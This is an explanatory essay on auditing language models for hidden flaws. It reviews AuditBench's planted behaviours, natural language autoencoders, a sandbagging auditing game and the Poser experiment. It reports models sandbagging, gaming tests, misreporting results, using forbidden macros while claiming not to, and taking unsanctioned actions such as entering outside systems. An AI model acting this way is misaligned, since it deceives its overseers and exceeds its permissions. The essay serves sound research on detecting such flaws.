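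Finally, the auditor can compare results from different methods. Li and Subramani found circuits for the same tasks with integrated gradients and with RelP, and measured overlap as the shared fraction of all components in either circuit. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap was 0.23. Two different tasks traced with integrated gradients overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. When methods disagree, the auditor still doesn't know which is wrong, and agreement is weak evidence if they share a flaw. Integrated gradients and RelP could share one, because both start from the difference between two prompts' activations, and these experiments used the same prompt pairs for both. For the coding agent, the evidence would be more convincing if comparing its lying and truthful runs identified the same heads as comparing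 the model with an earlier version, since these contrasts are likely to have different side effects.

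## What this means for auditing models

An auditor may want to know whether a model has a flaw that nobody has thought of, whether it has a particular flaw that someone suspects, or whether it is free of serious hidden flaws. Answering each question requires a different kind of contrast.

| Task | Contrast it needs |
|---|---|
| Find an unknown flaw | Ordinary behaviour, so that anything unusual stands out |
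| Confirm a suspected flaw | Cases with the flaw and similar cases without it |
| Certify that there is no serious flaw | Models known to have such flaws, to measure how often the method misses them, and harmless models, to measure false alarms |

Finding possible flaws is the least demanding task because an auditor who follows a wrong lead loses only the time spent checking it. Confirming that the chemistry model sandbags is harder because the auditor has to distinguish it from a model that never learned chemistry. Certifying that a model has no flaws relies on the method finding none, which is reassuring only if the method usually finds flaws that exist.

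Researchers mostly test auditing methods on model organisms, whose flaws they already know.

### Searching for planted flaws

In an early success, three of four teams of people discovered the objective of the model with false beliefs about reward models, having started without knowing it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model, which Kocher and colleagues later used to test diff mining. The model acquired its 52 false beliefs from documents about an invented Oxford study, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them.

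*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that earlier successes with this model relied crucially on access to its training data. An auditor with that access can search for the documents that describe the flaw. Outside auditors rarely have it, and most natural flaws probably have no such documents.

One model is also too few to compare methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, like the business reviewer's, is to flatter every user. Another, like the coding agent's, is to write code that works only for the known test cases but present it as a complete solution.

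Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. Synthetic document finetuning trains it on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so a further stage trained them not to. This stage used only examples of replies without a confession for half of the models, and KTO, which also penalises confessions, for the rest.

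An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model. It could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
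| Continuing a reply that the auditor has started, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's text. White-box tools, which use its internals, helped on some models. The success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 percent with a white-box tool for models trained on documents and then trained without KTO. It changed by less than one percentage point for the equivalent models trained on conversations, and fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models trained with KTO. Even where white-box tools helped, the best black-box tool did much better, at 86.6 percent.

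Honesty steering, whose vector came from a substitute pair of honest and dishonest replies, did worst. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false leads.

Sparse autoencoders had mixed results. On one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features (some of which related to regulation), and 15 of 16 with a black-box tool. On the model that tailors its code to the tests, one feature was for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the agent asked general coding questions instead of checking for prewritten answers.

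The agent got a better result with a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies and found the favouritism. By then it had an almost perfect contrastive pair, in which only the user's employer changed.

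AuditBench measures only how well a method finds flaws. Every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the scores don't show how often a method would flag a harmless model.

### Turning activations into text

Most white-box tools give the auditor numbers or feature labels to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder instead translates an activation into a few short passages of English. It has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. One training step works as follows:

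1. Take the model's activation $h$ at one token, from a middle or later layer.
2. Insert $h$ into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser writes an explanation $z$.
3. Give only $z$ to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to close estimates.

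The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1 and the reconstructions give 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser writes nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. The method needs no contrastive pairs or labels, and the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

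Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One case resembles the coding agent's false reports. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had computed its answer in advance, but didn't test the conclusion about deception.

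Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. These examples strongly support the explanations because they come from the training data, not from another reading of the activations.

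Edited explanations can also supply a contrast when there is no second prompt. In one experiment, the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation of one activation, reconstructed both versions and took the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$$

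Here $R$ is the reconstructor. The two explanations form a minimal pair, although the prompt never changed. Adding a multiple of $\Delta$ to the model's activation made odd answers more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. But the model's preference for even numbers was sensitive to small details, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment that replaced a planned rhyme, editing worked only about half the time.

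The explanations often contain false statements. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

An auditor can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but a claim that the model is trying to mislead someone is much harder to check, and such claims matter most in an audit. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that isn't in the activation. Each explanation also takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

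Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the natural language autoencoder to an AI agent auditing the model from the hidden-objectives study. The agent could identify the root cause, the model's knowledge of reward model biases, without seeing any training data. The researchers hadn't reliably achieved this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder also improved results when the agent could search all the training data. It didn't help when the agent could search only the pretraining data, because the agent found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately.

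This success depended partly on prior knowledge. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. The outputs of autoencoders trained at a later layer included references to individual biases but not to reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Telling sandbagging from inability

The hidden-objectives study and AuditBench contain only flawed models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also includes harmless ones. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to decide which were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging, Cedar on most tasks and Oak only on cybersecurity challenges.

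Both models did better when the prompt contained a password. The password gave the organisers a contrastive pair, which they could use to prove that the models were hiding ability. The blue team didn't have the password, and a real auditor wouldn't either. But the blue team could compare the models with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a smaller model it knew to be harmless.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives its confidence that each model was sandbagging.

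| Model | Truth | Confidence after phase one | Confidence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar. Yew was the harmless comparison model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so it found Yew's mistakes suspicious. The team may have overstated its confidence, because a sandbagger counted as caught only if the team reported at least 90 percent confidence.

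Black-box tests did badly because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. New prompts didn't separate sandbaggers from harmless models either, since they sometimes raised both groups' scores by similar amounts. An AI agent that analysed transcripts treated Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 percent as a possible sign that the model was choosing its score.

The probes came from the same kind of instructed pairs as Apollo's. They correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. After the game, the researchers used the password to unlock Cedar and found that its scores were higher when it was sandbagging, even after they accounted for which answers were right. Substitute pairs had therefore produced a useful signal for sandbagging learned in training. However, the probes also responded to harmless habits, such as Baobab's overuse of double negatives, and didn't distinguish sandbagging from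 full effort on Oak. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them and had no good way to confirm their correct lead on Cedar.

Training worked better. The blue team finetuned a model on one correct solution to a task, expecting this to bring out an ability the model was hiding but teach little to a model that lacked it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, but Baobab also gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the harmless comparison model gained 10 on a reasoning test.

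The team ran out of time to try this training on Oak's cybersecurity challenges. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's accuracy there by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training went beyond the ability that the password unlocked. A large improvement after training is a reason to suspect sandbagging, but it doesn't measure the extent of it.

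Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. This needs no negative case. The auditor of the chemistry model could train it on correct answers to similar questions and then measure its ability, without first proving that it was hiding anything. But the auditor needs correct answers to the right kind of question, because training Oak on other tasks did not release its cybersecurity skills. The business plan has no answer key, so this method would be hard to apply to subtle flattery.

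### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow finetuning changes a small, readable part of a model, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments, whereas natural flaws may be spread more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents without KTO and 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations with KTO, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that acquired its flaw by accident.

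Results from the sandbagging models could overstate or understate how well these methods would work on a natural sandbagger, one that was not deliberately trained to underperform. Their training taught them directly when to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. A natural sandbagger might have to plan in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read the plan. It might also resist training meant to bring out its abilities, which would make that method less effective. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned reflexes, without representing themselves as underperforming on purpose. If so, the probes' partial success with Cedar could understate how well probes would work on a model that does represent its underperformance as deliberate.

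The best-documented cases of natural misbehaviour came to light through what the models did. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's July 2026 evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models entered outside systems. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts led to three of them. That search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, and a later scan of the set revealed the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, and it found all four known cases again, which served as a positive control.

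With Opus 4.6, the researchers already knew from the model's outputs that it switched languages and misreported the tool's result, and the explanations helped them work out why. A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to discovering something hidden, the model's apparent motive. The user had told the model not to use macros, a kind of code shortcut. The code showed that the model used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Its visible text contained no reasoning about this, but the explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader.

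Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, now include white-box findings on ordinary models. For example, internal readouts linked Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43 percent of audit transcripts. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence. For earlier models, cheema reports lower figures of 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

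The rise is worrying if the readouts are accurate, but interpreting the percentages requires a false alarm rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated one for their method by applying it to real coding sessions with Opus 4.6. It flagged 2 of 50 sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts. Real use thus provided examples in which the model presumably didn't think it was being tested, although the researchers can't be certain what it believed in those sessions.

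### Can an audit certify a model?

A pessimist could argue that methods like these will never be able to certify a model:

1. To show that a finding is specific to a flaw, an auditor needs comparable cases without the flaw.
2. For deception, sandbagging and subtle sycophancy, auditors often have no such cases that they can label reliably.
3. They therefore often can't tell whether a finding reflects the flaw or something that merely accompanies it.
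4. If nobody knows what a method responds to, its failure to find anything isn't evidence that the flaw is absent.
5. These methods therefore can't certify that a model has no hidden flaw.

An experiment in *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) supports the first premise. The researchers trained 18 models to behave well and another 18 to misbehave when they were unlikely to be caught. The task was to pick out the bad model in each of 324 pairs, using only prompts on which both models gave the same answer. They used contrastive pairs of prompts about stronger and weaker monitoring to compute a direction meant to represent the belief that misbehaving was safe. Adding this direction made the bad models misbehave, which identified them in every pair. But subtracting it worked equally well, and random noise identified the bad model in 98 percent of pairs. Without these controls, the researchers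 could easily have concluded that they had found the belief behind the misbehaviour.

The second premise is true of many single prompts, but not in general. Auditors can sometimes get negative cases from truthful runs of the same prompt, from an earlier version of the model, from real use, or from models known to be harmless.

The fourth premise is wrong as it stands. A smoke alarm that also goes off for burnt toast isn't specific to fires, but if it rarely misses a fire, its silence is still good evidence that there isn't one. Similarly, the noise in *Poser* separates bad models from good ones without revealing anything about how a model decides to misbehave. Certification therefore depends on how many flaws a method misses, which auditors can measure only on models they know are flawed.

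Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and a method flags 60 of them along with 180 of the 900 harmless models. Of the 760 unflagged models, 40 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If the method flags only 20 of the flawed models and the same 180 harmless ones, 80 of the 800 unflagged models are flawed. The chance of a flaw is then still 10 percent, so a clean result is no evidence that a model is harmless.

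Current tests are too small to establish a low miss rate. Even if a tool found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours, it could still miss nearly one in five flaws of the same kind, because a tool that finds 81 percent of them would find 14 in a row about 5 percent of the time. The best tool's actual success rate was 58 percent. The sandbagging game had only two sandbaggers in its main round, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from it. A larger benchmark would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't show that natural flaws are as easy to find as the benchmark's.

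A defender of these methods can reply that they don't have to certify anything and only need to produce leads that other evidence can confirm. The faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian is an example of such evidence. In another case, an agent followed up sparse autoencoder features about regulation and confirmed the bias by asking the model about AI policy. In both cases, the final evidence didn't depend on whether the method was specific.

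This reply is convincing for finding unknown flaws, as long as auditors can pick out the good leads from the bad ones. Honesty steering made audits worse because the agent spent its effort on false confessions. For confirming a suspected flaw, the reply works when the lead points to something people can check, such as a training document, a prompt change or a test log. It works less well for motives, and it didn't help with Cedar, where the blue team had the right lead and set it aside. It doesn't help with certification, because auditors can't follow up on a flaw that produced no lead.

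Developers who argue that a model is safe therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, a review of the training actually used and an assessment of the finished models. Together, these would be very strong evidence if they were independent, but the same blind spot could affect several of them. For example, tests that miss a flaw in the current model may also have missed it in its predecessors.

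For unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It also lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.
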